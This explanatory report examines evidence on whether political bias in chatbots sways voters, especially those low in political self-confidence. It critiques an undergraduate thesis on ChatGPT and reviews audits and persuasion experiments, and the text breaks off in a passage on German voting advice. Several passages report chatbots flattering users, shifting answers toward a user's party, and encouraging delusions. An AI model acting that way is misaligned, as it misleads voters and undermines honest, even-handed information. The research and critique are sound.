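# Political bias in chatbots and its influence on voters, especially those with low confidence: the evidence and its limits

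## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true?

Political bias in chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini is a tendency to favour one party, candidate or ideology in what they write. It matters for elections because voters have begun using chatbots to prepare for them. In September 2026 Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT to find the candidates who best represented his values. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes him as one of a growing number of people doing this in the United States, where about half of adults say they use chatbots. A month later, McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) described concern that chatbots which recommend candidates could influence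 voters' decisions.

In its strong form, the claim is that biased chatbots change election results by swaying voters who are unsure of their own political judgement. The weak form, which can be true even if the strong form is false, is that a biased chatbot can change some people's voting intentions. Voting intentions are what people say they would do in an election, not the votes they cast.

Published statements tend to fall between the two. In *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*, GeekWire warns that bias in the underlying models can influence people's opinions without their knowledge, "potentially affecting voting and policy decisions". In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) ask how even small skews in widely used platforms may influence democratic processes. In *A Framework to Assess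 the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) cite scholars, governments and industry leaders who fear the manipulation of public opinion.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), one of the main experiments, studied conversations with chatbots around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In its peer review file, the psychologists and political scientists who ran it came close to the strong form of the claim, telling reviewers that such chatbots, at large scale, "could have a meaningful influence on election outcomes". One reviewer had cautioned that this might be an overreach. None of these statements singles out voters who doubt themselves; that part of the strong form goes back to a student thesis.

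### Chatbots and two kinds of bias

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each fragment that might come next. The software then picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Developers usually train a model first on a large and varied body of writing, then on examples and ratings of good answers. A chatbot is a product built on a language model. It adds a chat window, often web search, and commonly standing instructions that the user does not see. An older tool, the voting advice application, instead matches a user's policy views with the positions of parties or candidates.

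A chatbot has a political lean if its answers consistently tend to favour one party, candidate or ideology. Chatbots also tend to agree with whoever is typing. Johnson told NPR that ChatGPT is "kind of a people pleaser". A chatbot that agrees with a conservative in one conversation and a socialist in the next has no lean in this sense, though it may strengthen both users' opinions.

Instructed bias is a lean that researchers or operators give a chatbot by telling it to take a side. In their American experiment, Lin and colleagues instructed the chatbot to argue for Kamala Harris or for Donald Trump. A campaign could do the same with its own chatbot. A default lean is one a chatbot shows when nobody has told it to take a side. It can come from the original training text, the ratings in the second round of training, or the web pages that the chatbot finds and summarises. *A conversational AI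 toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes ideological biases that vary with a model's training.

Outsiders can seldom trace a chatbot's default political lean to its source. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that AI companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or how they choose which sources to use. Researchers therefore rely on audits, which systematically test how a chatbot answers a fixed set of questions. OpenAI says it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT's answers politically neutral.

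The two kinds of bias, instructed and default, need separate evidence. A chatbot instructed to win a voter over will choose its arguments for that purpose, answer objections and keep returning to the subject. A default lean may be only the order in which two candidates' records appear, or a warmer adjective for one of them. An experiment with instructed bias can show what a chatbot can do when told to persuade, but it cannot show that the chatbot on a voter's phone does the same without such instructions. Most versions of the strong claim are about the chatbot on the voter's phone.

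### What an experiment measures

People who ask chatbots about elections probably differ from people who don't in ways such as age, schooling and interest in politics. Simply comparing how the two groups vote would confuse those differences with the chatbot's influence. A randomised experiment avoids this by using chance to decide who talks to the chatbot. In an experiment on immigration policy, Chen and colleagues randomly divided participants into four groups. Two talked with a chatbot that argued for a pro-immigration position (in one group it posed as a human), a third watched a video of a teacher making the case, and the fourth, the placebo group, watched a video on an unrelated subject. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in respects that nobody measured. With enough participants, researchers can therefore attribute a later difference between the groups to the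 treatment. The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome that a randomly assigned treatment causes.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Ten voters face a choice between candidates A and B, and each marks a preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for A) to 100 (strongly for B). A random draw sends five of them to a chatbot with instructions to argue for B, and the other five to a chatbot that talks about cooking. By luck, both groups start with the same scores: 10, 30, 45, 70 and 95, an average of 50. Afterwards the cooking group still averages 50 and the other group averages 52. The treatment effect is two points. Had some piece of news lifted all ten voters by a point in the meantime, the averages would be 51 and 53 and the effect would still be two, which is the reason for having a comparison group. (A real experiment needs far more than ten people, since luck rarely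 produces such even groups.)

The table shows three ways in which the same five voters could have reached an average of 52. That average does not necessarily mean that two per cent of voters switched to B.

| What happened in the group that heard the case for B | Scores afterwards | Average | Voters who crossed from A's side to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five moved by two points | 12, 32, 47, 72, 97 | 52 | None |
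| A firm supporter of A softened by ten points | 20, 30, 45, 70, 95 | 52 | None |
| A lukewarm supporter of A moved by ten points | 10, 30, 55, 70, 95 | 52 | One in five |

In two of the cases, nobody switches despite the two-point effect, while in the third, the same effect comes with a fifth of the group switching. Nobody can convert a change in how warmly people feel into a change in votes without knowing who moved and from where. A reviewer of the paper by Lin and colleagues raised this problem, arguing that a partisan who moves from 100 to 98 has changed little and that the people of interest are those who cross 50. In their published reply, the researchers agreed that movement at the extremes would probably not change votes.

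Even a single score can be read in more than one way. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, political communication researchers who also reviewed the paper, asked what a score of 50 means. It could mean equal support for both candidates, equal dislike of both, or indifference. A score of 80 could mean imperfect support for one candidate or imperfect dislike of the other.

Besides the preference scale, Lin and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to vote, also from 0 to 100, and whom they would choose if the election were held that day, with a third-party candidate and several forms of abstention among the options. Changes in the answers to the last question can be expressed as a percentage of participants, but they are still changes in intentions. The American experiment had no cooking chatbot for comparison, and participants heard the case for either Harris or Trump. The gap between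 those two groups therefore combines two effects in opposite directions, and is larger than the effect of hearing either case compared with hearing neither.

### Who is an unsure voter?

A voter can be "unsure" in at least five senses. The strong claim concerns political self-confidence, which is how far a person trusts their own political knowledge and judgement. Political scientists use a near equivalent, internal political efficacy, which *How Internal Political Efficacy Translates Political Knowledge Into Political Participation* defines as the feeling that one can understand political facts and processes and influence politics successfully. Surveys measure it by asking whether people agree with statements such as "I consider myself to be well qualified to participate in politics". A related measure asks people to rate their own knowledge. *What is the best proxy for political knowledge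 in surveys?* compares rating one's knowledge to reporting whether one knows the parts of a car, and efficacy to feeling confident driving it.

Attitude certainty is narrower, since it is how sure a person is of one opinion. *Values and attitude certainty* (Blankenship, Kane and Machacek, 2022) divides it into clarity, the feeling that one knows what one's attitude is, and correctness, the feeling that the attitude is the right one to have. The questions in *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* are therefore about a single policy, drug testing for welfare recipients. The answers would be weak evidence of how well the same people think they understand politics in general.

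Political knowledge is what a person knows about politics, which researchers test with factual questions. *Decomposing political Knowledge* (Lee and Matsuo, 2017) separates the accuracy of people's answers from their confidence in them, which distinguishes the misinformed, who are confident and wrong, from the uninformed. Political interest is how much a person wants to follow politics. Being undecided means only that a person has not yet made a choice in a particular race.

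Voters with little political self-confidence can still be knowledgeable, interested in politics and certain of their choice. For example, a retired court clerk might read two newspapers a day and get nine out of ten factual questions right, yet feel that politics is too complicated for her. She might also have voted for the same party for thirty years and have no doubt that she will do so again. A bar owner might get only three questions right, ignore the campaign and be undecided about the Senate race, yet consider himself an excellent judge of politics. If a chatbot influenced his choice but not hers, it would be fair to say that chatbots sway unsure voters, but the result would be evidence against the claim about low self-confidence.

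A moderator is a characteristic that the size of a treatment effect varies with. To show that self-confidence is a moderator, researchers have to measure self-confidence itself, ideally before the conversation. Lin and colleagues, for instance, recorded political involvement, which is closer to interest. Researchers randomly assign people to the chatbot but not to a level of confidence, so if less confident people moved further, the cause might be their age, schooling or weaker party ties. The scale can also mislead, because a voter who starts at the maximum of 100 cannot move up. A group with many firm partisans may appear resistant to a chatbot on its own side for that reason alone.

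### The links in the chain

The strong claim joins seven separate propositions, and no single type of study can test them all.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The chatbot leans | Audits of the products that voters use, with no instruction to take a side |
| Voters are exposed to the lean | Surveys and usage records that show who asks chatbots about politics, and how often |
| The lean moves voting intentions | Randomised experiments with a lean like the one voters meet |
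| It moves less confident voters more | Experiments that measure self-confidence beforehand and have enough participants to compare groups |
| The shift lasts | Repeat interviews with the same people weeks later |
| The shift becomes a vote | Turnout records, and reports from voters after election day |
| The votes do not cancel out | Estimates of the net effect across all chatbots and rival sources, set against the winning margin |

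Exposure is the share of voters who get political content from chatbots, and how much of it they get. Experiments don't measure exposure, because the researchers bring the participants and the chatbot together. Chen and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller, who divided persuasion into receiving a message and then accepting it. An experiment measures acceptance among people who have already received the message. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that outside the laboratory, people often choose whether to talk to a persuasive AI, many contrasting messages compete for their attention, and they can ignore a source altogether.

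Persistence, the share of an initial shift that remains at a later date, matters because most conversations take place days or weeks before the vote. But people whose preferences have changed do not automatically vote differently, as an expert points out in heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*. The secret ballot makes this link hard to test, because researchers can often find out whether someone voted but must rely on that person's word for how they voted.

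Changed votes can cancel out. Two popular chatbots may lean in opposite directions, or one chatbot may win over some voters and irritate others into voting for the other side. A chatbot's effect also depends on what the voter would have consulted without it. Johnson worked through his ballot with ChatGPT instead of with a friend or relative. If the friend would have pressed the same candidates on him just as hard, a lean in ChatGPT didn't change his vote. If the friend was more partisan than ChatGPT, the chatbot may even have reduced the slant in what he heard.

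The link about less confident voters concerns who is most at risk. Chatbots could change an election result without it, because a lean that moved every kind of voter equally could still decide a close race. The rates at the remaining links multiply. Suppose 200 of 1,000 voters ask a chatbot about the election and its lean changes the intentions of ten. If five of those ten still hold their new intentions on election day, and four of the five vote accordingly, the lean has changed four votes. If only 50 voters had asked, the same rates would yield one vote. A second chatbot with the opposite lean and the same reach would bring the expected net gain to zero.

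## Where does the claim about low-confidence voters come from?

The most direct source for this part of the strong claim is Goodman (2024), *How harmful is the political bias in ChatGPT?*, an undergraduate honours thesis in political science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Goodman predicted that ChatGPT's left-leaning bias would mostly influence people who know little about politics and people with little confidence in what they know. Goodman reasoned that someone in the second group might understand an issue well but not trust that understanding enough to answer without adopting what ChatGPT said.

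The prediction drew on research outside politics, including a chess experiment in which players who lost confidence in their own ability relied more on an AI's suggestions. Goodman recognized that this experiment could not establish whether the same would happen in politics, because people tie their political opinions to their identity and rarely do so with chess moves. One aim of the thesis was to find out whether low self-confidence could override that attachment.

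Goodman reports in the abstract that the data confirmed the prediction. Confident and knowledgeable participants voted in line with their party, while those low in both were "more susceptible to shifting their vote based on the model's recommendation". The votes were mock rulings on two court cases, not choices between candidates or parties, and participants saw a list of arguments for and against instead of a recommendation. Someone who read only the abstract could mistake the result for a finding about elections.

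### The survey

Goodman sent a link, mainly to UCLA students, that opened one of two versions of a survey at random. Acting as a Supreme Court judge, participants read a short passage about a case and ruled on it, then did the same for a second case. One version attributed the information to ChatGPT and the other to SCOTUSblog, a specialist website about the Supreme Court. Goodman chose SCOTUSblog because few students would know it, whereas many would have reacted to a name like Fox News or the *New York Times*.

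In the first case, participants decided whether to overrule *Chevron* deference, a 1984 doctrine under which judges accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In the second, *McCutcheon v. Federal Election Commission*, they decided whether caps on the total amount one donor may give to federal campaigns violate the First Amendment. Goodman counted a vote to keep *Chevron* or uphold the caps as the Democratic position, and the opposite votes as the Republican one.

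Goodman also chose *Chevron* deliberately, expecting participants to know nothing about it and so to depend entirely on the passage. That makes it easier for a passage to have an effect, but harder to interpret the effect as political persuasion. A student who has never heard of *Chevron* has no opinion on it to abandon, and may not know which ruling the Democratic Party prefers. Participants also gave no ruling before reading the passage, so the survey could not record whether anyone changed their mind.

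### How the participants ruled

The participants who saw ChatGPT's name were keener to overrule *Chevron*, although Goodman's prediction about ChatGPT's bias implied that they would be keener to keep it.

| Result | ChatGPT version | SCOTUSblog version |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for overruling *Chevron*, all participants | 50 points | 15 points (57 to 42 per cent) |
| Liberals who voted to overrule *Chevron* | 83 per cent | 40 per cent |
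| Majority for upholding the caps on donations, all participants | 52 points | 30 points |

A majority of 50 points means that roughly 75 per cent voted to overrule *Chevron* and 25 per cent to keep it. The ChatGPT version therefore raised the vote for overruling by about 18 percentage points, from 57 per cent. Among liberals the difference was 43 points, and the majority moved from the Democratic side to the Republican one. On the donation caps, the ChatGPT version also had the larger majority, but for the Democratic position. A left-leaning text would not be expected to move people in opposite directions on the two cases.

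Goodman attributes the difference to effort. Students expect ChatGPT to be easy to read, so they may have paid attention to its passage, whereas SCOTUSblog looked like academic work, so they may have skimmed it and voted more or less at random. Random voting would bring a result closer to an even split, and the votes were closer to even in the SCOTUSblog version of both cases. Goodman also suggests that ChatGPT's neutral appearance helped liberals put their feelings aside. Both ideas are guesses, because the survey didn't measure attention or emotion.

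A simpler possibility is that the difference arose by luck. Goodman does not give the number of participants anywhere in the text, or a significance test, which would show how often luck produces a difference at least that large. Without the numbers, a reader cannot tell whether 83 per cent of liberals means five people out of six or fifty out of sixty. If 30 people had taken each version, luck alone would produce a gap of 18 points or more, in either direction, about one time in seven. A researcher would need somewhat more than 100 people per version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of 18 points.

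Other results in the thesis suggest that some groups were tiny. The two versions of the survey together included only three Republicans. On a reliability scale from 1 to 10, conservatives gave the *New York Times* an average of 2 in one version and 8 in the other, although the question was the same. Goodman treats the 8 as an outlier caused by the small number of conservatives, which is surely right, but the same caution applies to the thesis's other small groups.

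### A test of a name, not of a bias

Goodman writes that "the two sources presented an identical list of pros and cons" for each case. If so, any political slant in the lists was also identical and cannot explain a difference between the two groups. Only the source named on the list differed, so the experiment tests whether people respond differently to the same arguments when they think ChatGPT supplied them, not whether a slanted answer persuades anyone.

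The thesis is inconsistent on this point. Elsewhere, Goodman refers to "the text from ChatGPT" and attributes part of its influence to a user-friendly style, but identical lists could not differ in style. If the wording did differ, the passages could have varied in clarity, length or emphasis as well as in political lean, and Goodman did not measure the lean of either. The evidence that ChatGPT leans left came from earlier research on other questions, and a chatbot that favours the left on a political questionnaire may still summarise an administrative law doctrine even-handedly.

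Larger experiments on source labels give little reason to expect a big effect from a name. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, which was not a statistically significant difference, and almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label. The researchers had calculated in advance that they needed 1,500 people to detect a three-point difference between the AI and human labels.

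In *Artificial Influence?*, everyone in the treated groups talked to the same version of ChatGPT about a false or unsupported belief, but the researchers told some of them that they were talking to an expert or to another survey participant. The conversations reduced people's certainty in the belief under all three descriptions. ChatGPT's name did not produce a significantly larger reduction than the fellow participant's, although the expert's did. Names can matter, then, but these experiments make a swing of 43 points among liberals look more like noise, or a difference in the passages, than the power of ChatGPT's name. (Neither experiment used SCOTUSblog or asked for a ruling, so they cannot rule out something peculiar to Goodman's comparison.)

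Goodman concluded that ChatGPT's bias "might be harmless", and ended the thesis by saying, more firmly, that people need not be wary of it. The experiment cannot show either that the bias is harmless or that it is harmful. If both groups read the same list, they received the same amount of bias, so the result would have looked the same even if that bias were harmful.

### Who was confident, and who was influenced?

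The claim about unsure voters requires a good measure of self-confidence, however well bias was tested. Near the end of the survey, Goodman asked participants how they would answer a friend who wanted to know why the Democratic Party's stance on immigration had shifted to the right. Participants then rated how certain they were of their answer, from "very sure" to "unsure", and this single rating was the measure of self-confidence.

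The measure covers only confidence in one answer to one difficult question. The self-doubting court clerk in the earlier example might have read about immigration policy that morning and call herself sure, while the self-assured bar owner might admit to not knowing the answer. Goodman also treats confidence and knowledge as going together, but none of the participants who were "very sure" answered correctly, while some of the "unsure" did.

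Another problem is that participants rated their certainty after reading the passages and ruling on the cases. Struggling through an unfamiliar legal doctrine could make a person less sure of anything political. In the 1,968-person experiment reported in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with the language model GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in their beliefs about subjects such as housing and immigration. If the passages in Goodman's survey affected confidence, the "unsure" groups in its two versions may have contained different kinds of people.

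Goodman measured political knowledge by how often people followed political news, whether they voted and how involved they were. These are measures of what this report calls interest, not knowledge. Goodman acknowledges in the thesis that this was a shortcut to keep the survey brief.

Influence was harder still to measure. After seeing that the ChatGPT group had favoured overruling *Chevron*, Goodman decided to count liberals who voted to overrule it as influenced by ChatGPT and those who voted to keep it as having resisted. But 40 per cent of liberals in the SCOTUSblog version also voted to overrule, and ChatGPT cannot have influenced them. Some liberals in the ChatGPT version would presumably have voted to overrule whatever name was on the passage, and their individual rulings cannot show which ones. The definition also reverses the original prediction, because a liberal whom a left-leaning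 answer had persuaded to keep *Chevron* would count as having resisted it.

Even by this definition, the results do not follow the pattern described in the abstract. Goodman reports that support for keeping *Chevron* in the ChatGPT version was highest in two groups, the "sure" and the "unsure". If doubt made people easier to influence, support should have been lowest among the "unsure" and risen with confidence. Instead, the least confident participants were among the most resistant. Goodman nevertheless emphasises the "sure" group, concludes that high confidence reduces ChatGPT's influence, and does not explain the result for the "unsure" group.

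In the donation case, the "unsure" group differed from the three more confident groups, but not in a way that suggests it followed ChatGPT. It was the only group in the ChatGPT version without a majority for the Democratic position, which was to uphold the caps. But overall support for that position was higher in the ChatGPT version than in the SCOTUSblog version, so if ChatGPT's name had any effect on this case, it pushed people towards upholding the caps.

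To learn whether ChatGPT influenced unsure people more, Goodman would have had to compare unsure people's votes between the two versions, do the same for confident people, and see which difference was larger. Suppose ChatGPT's name changes nobody's vote, and in both versions 80 per cent of unsure participants and 60 per cent of confident participants vote to overrule *Chevron*. Someone who looked only at the ChatGPT version would still count a larger share of the unsure participants as "influenced".

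Goodman makes part of this comparison, and the result points away from the claim. Participants who were "sure" or "somewhat sure" voted to keep *Chevron* more often in the SCOTUSblog version than in the ChatGPT version. Taken at face value, this means ChatGPT's name influenced fairly confident people. The thesis doesn't describe the corresponding gap for the "unsure", so we can't compare the two groups.

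The results for political knowledge have the same weakness. In the ChatGPT version, 80 per cent of those who followed political news every day took the Democratic position on the donation caps, compared with 25 per cent of those who followed it a few times a year. Goodman reads this as evidence that knowledgeable people are harder to influence. But in the SCOTUSblog version, the figures were 63 per cent and zero. The infrequent news readers mostly voted against the Democratic position whichever name they saw, so the gap between the two groups more likely reflects existing differences between them than ChatGPT's influence.

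Samples would have to be far larger to settle the question. Detecting a difference in effect between the more and less confident halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size in the whole sample, because each half has only half the participants and the comparison carries the uncertainty of both. Detecting an 18-point difference between two halves would take more than 800 people, and Goodman divided the participants into four levels of confidence.

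Goodman acknowledges several of these limits in the thesis. The participants were mostly left-leaning students, typically aged 18 to 23, and Goodman recommends repeating the experiment with a larger and more varied group. Goodman also warns that the order of the two cases may have affected the results, that scarce data could explain an even split among the "unsure", and that the link between knowledge and confidence does not show which causes which. These cautions are sensible for an undergraduate project with a short survey, but they are missing from the abstract, which describes the relationship with self-confidence as "confirmed".

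### Has anyone else measured political self-confidence?

No published experiment appears to have measured people's political self-confidence before they used a chatbot and then compared how much its bias changed the voting intentions of more and less confident people. Researchers have often used related measures. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, participants rated how certain they were of their views on immigration or school education, rather than their political self-confidence, and did so only after the attempt to persuade them. Lin and colleagues tested whether any of 19 characteristics predicted which of their Canadian participants were easier to persuade. The characteristics included political interest and trust in AI, but not political self-confidence.

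The closest match comes from Germany. A week before the 2024 European Parliament election, Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, had 331 people try a chatbot that worked like a voting advice application. Before using it, participants rated from 1 to 4 how much they trusted their own abilities to participate in politics, so the chatbot could not affect their answers. This measures political self-confidence directly, though again with a single question.

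Participants who rated themselves 2 were more likely than those who rated themselves 4 to feel that the chatbot had improved their understanding of politics. Their odds of giving a higher rating were about two and a half times as high, after the researchers adjusted for education, political orientation and attitude towards AI. For the least confident, who rated themselves 1, the odds were about one and a half times as high, and the difference was not statistically significant. Self-confidence also did not significantly predict whether people felt informed enough to vote after using the chatbot, or whether they thought it had favoured some parties.

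Feeling better informed could make people more open to a chatbot's lean, or it could give them firmer reasons for a choice they had already made. Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking participants, before and after the conversation, to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were ever to vote for each of the main parties. But the published results do not show whether those ratings changed more among people with low self-confidence. Even that breakdown would only be suggestive, because the study had no comparison group of people who did not use the chatbot.

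## Do the chatbots people use favour one political side?

Goodman took the premise that ChatGPT leans left from earlier research, which was fairly consistent but mostly used American questions and tested models outside the chatbot products people use. Newer audits have found models steering left-leaning voters to the Communist Party in Japan, over-recommending the far right in Germany, and shifting slightly towards the user's own party in the United States. It is therefore too simple to say that chatbots lean left, because the lean varies with the country, the question, the sources the chatbot uses and the person asking, and each way of measuring it misses something.

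### Questionnaires and rated answers

The oldest method is to give a language model the kind of online quiz people take to find out where they stand politically. In the 2024 paper *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (large language models), David Rozado gave 11 such quizzes to 24 conversational models. Most of the answers were left of centre.

A quiz is cheap and easy to repeat. But its writers decide which opinions count as left or right, and it usually makes the chatbot choose between fixed options, which few voters ask it to do. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) similarly objects that multiple-choice tests cover a small part of everyday use and overlook how bias can emerge in realistic conversations.

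Researchers can instead let models write freely and ask people to judge the answers. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this in a 2025 working paper, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*. More than 10,000 Americans judged answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. On most of the questions, they saw nearly all the models as slanting left. Democrats also saw a left slant, though less strongly than Republicans, so Republican suspicion of technology companies cannot fully explain the result. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, participants saw less slant.

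Perceived slant is a better guide to how an answer comes across than to whether it is fair. An accurate answer may seem slanted when the facts favour one side, and readers may miss an omission if they don't already know what was left out.

Results can differ greatly between products. Digital Trends describes a *Washington Post* test of models from six companies. In that test, OpenAI's gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80 per cent of the time, while Google's Gemini gave arguments from both sides in more than 90 per cent of its answers. The test used short answers, which leave less room for a second point of view than the long ones chatbots often write.

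Human judges are slow and expensive, so many newer studies use language models to grade chatbots' answers. These models can grade thousands of answers in a day, but they may be politically biased themselves.

### The model and the product

Most audits use software to send questions straight to a model through an application programming interface (API), but voters use the finished product, which may also have filters and a memory of earlier conversations. For example, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that the standing instructions for every Claude.ai conversation cover political neutrality. An audit through the API would normally omit them.

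Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how much ChatGPT's behaviour differs between the API and the website. They tried 14 opening messages, about subjects such as conspiracy theories and grandiose beliefs, on two ChatGPT models in both settings. That made 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another language model playing the user. Two research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back.

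The older model, GPT-4o, showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the website version showed more harmful behaviour. Yet OpenAI described the API versions in its documentation as a way to evaluate how the models behave on the website. Kirgis and colleagues also found that the same API version reversed its behaviour within two months.

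These conversations were not about politics, so the sizes of the gaps don't carry over to political lean. More troubling, the direction of the gap differed between two models from one company, so a researcher who has only API results cannot apply a standard correction to estimate what users see. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) draws the more general conclusion in its title.

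Chatbots' answers change over time, so researchers need to test them repeatedly. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes a project that queried 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024 and collected more than 16 million responses about the American election. Even that many responses cannot show what a chatbot tells a particular voter when it can draw on their earlier conversations.

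### What ChatGPT told 160 voters

Researchers have often studied this kind of personalisation with invented users. *AI Pandering* (2026), for example, had language models play people with different political views in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's chatbot. Invented users may state their politics much more explicitly than real people, whose history with ChatGPT might consist of recipes, homework and a few complaints about petrol prices.

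*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, reports an audit of the real accounts of 160 American ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. The audit ran from 31 October to 3 November, the last days before the 2026 midterm vote.

Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. One asked whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race, given that the user cared most about the cost of living.

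The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Repeating each setting shows how much the answers vary by chance, since ChatGPT rarely writes the same answer twice. For example, if a user's two memory-off answers differ in slant by 0.5 points by chance, and answers with memory on differ from those with memory off by 0.6 points, only the extra 0.1 counts as an effect of memory.

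Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received the four answers to each question together, in random order, and were not told which ones had used memory.

Turning memory on moved the chatbots' answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). That is about 0.08 points on the seven-point scale, based on the project's own conversion of a similar figure, as if one answer in twelve had moved by a whole point and the rest had not changed. A shift this large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. Memory had the largest effect on answers to questions about news.

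The judges found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, Tameez (2026) quotes the project's post, which reported that answers with memory were 3 per cent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

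Two examples in the post show much larger shifts than the average. When a Michigan Democrat cared most about protecting democracy, the chatbot's answer scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. When an Ohio Republican cared most about drug prices, the answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. Both answers moved towards the user's party, but the Republican's became balanced as a result, so a shift towards a user's side is not always a move away from neutrality.

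If a judge reads every answer as slightly more left-wing than it is, the error largely cancels out when answers with and without memory are compared. The error would still distort an estimate of where ChatGPT stands overall. The comparison doesn't provide that estimate, because ChatGPT could move Democrats and Republicans equally far in opposite directions around a midpoint that was itself left, right or centre.

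The Algorithms+Elections Project says these results are preliminary and may change. Its participants were willing to let software send questions from their accounts, and political scientists wrote the questions. Even with memory off, a model often still has access to a user's name and approximate location. If ChatGPT used that information in all four answers, the audit would understate the effect of personalisation.

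### Asking outright for a party

ChatGPT seldom named a candidate in the Princeton audit, but McQue reported in the same week that chatbots were recommending candidates to voters. Different products or more insistent requests could explain the difference. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) found that the models tested usually recommended a party when pressed directly.

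In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI during the last week of Japan's election campaign in February 2026. They sent 36,300 requests from invented voters through the companies' APIs. Each request gave the voter's sex, region and type of area, listed 11 parties, and told the model to search the web and choose one party. All but a small comparison group of requests also gave the voter's left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on one of 12 issues.

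When the models were given no opinion, they showed no general lean to the left. Three of them named the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) in 41 to 50 per cent of cases, and the other two refused to choose in more than half. The Communist Party's share was at most 7 per cent.

A voter's opinions strongly affected which party the models recommended. When a voter opposed amending Japan's pacifist constitution, the probability of a Communist recommendation rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Support for an amendment raised the probability of an LDP recommendation by 50 to 68 points. By comparison, a voter's sex, region and type of area made little difference.

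Recommending a left-wing party to a left-wing voter is not in itself evidence of bias, but that does not explain why the models so often chose the Communists over other parties that held the same positions, most consistently the Social Democrats. The Communist Party had said in a newspaper questionnaire that it was neither for nor against closer relations with China, yet GPT-5 Mini recommended it 60 points more often when a voter wanted cooperation with China.

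The pattern also had exceptions that the paper's title leaves out. The researchers classed support for a lower consumption tax and for more foreign workers as left-leaning, but neither position made any of the five models much more likely to recommend the Communist Party. GPT-5 Mini recommended the LDP to most of the voters who wanted more foreign workers.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sources the models can read. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, on an open website, while major Japanese news organisations have put up technical barriers against AI companies' software. The party's site was among those the models cited most. When the researchers asked models to sort web pages into news and public relations, the models labelled some party pages as news almost every time. If their explanation is right, a chatbot can lean politically without anyone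 at an AI company intending it. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) warns news organisations that blocking AI may give partisan sources more influence.

The researchers' follow-up tests suggest that explanation is incomplete. In March they repeated the experiment without web search, and left-leaning opinions still made the models more likely to recommend the Communist Party. The effect weakened substantially in two of the four models but held steady or grew in the other two. In a smaller test of newer models, left-leaning opinions raised Communist recommendations from GPT-5.4 by 56 points with search and 60 without it, and from Claude Opus 4.6 by 43 and 42. The two versions of Grok, whose main sources were national newspapers, showed some of the largest effects.

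Models may have learned from the party's open pages during training, in which case sources would still play a role, but the experiment did not test this. The prompt may also have contributed by listing the Communists ahead of the Social Democrats and Reiwa Shinsengumi, another left-wing party. The voters were also unusually simple, each with one opinion and one question.

In Germany, Google's Gemini 3 Flash tilted towards the far right. Atkinson and Saproza gave it the views of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election and asked which party each should support. In a survey, these voters had marked their position on three issues (taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy) from 1 to 11, and each issue's importance to them from 1 to 5. The researchers asked Gemini to base its advice on these answers, but the files they uploaded also listed the party each person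 had voted for, which may have influenced the advice.

The researchers compared Gemini's advice with a formula similar to those in voting advice applications. It scores party *j* by its distance from the voter:

Closeness to party *j* = −Σ *wᵢ* |*xᵢ* − *zᵢⱼ*|

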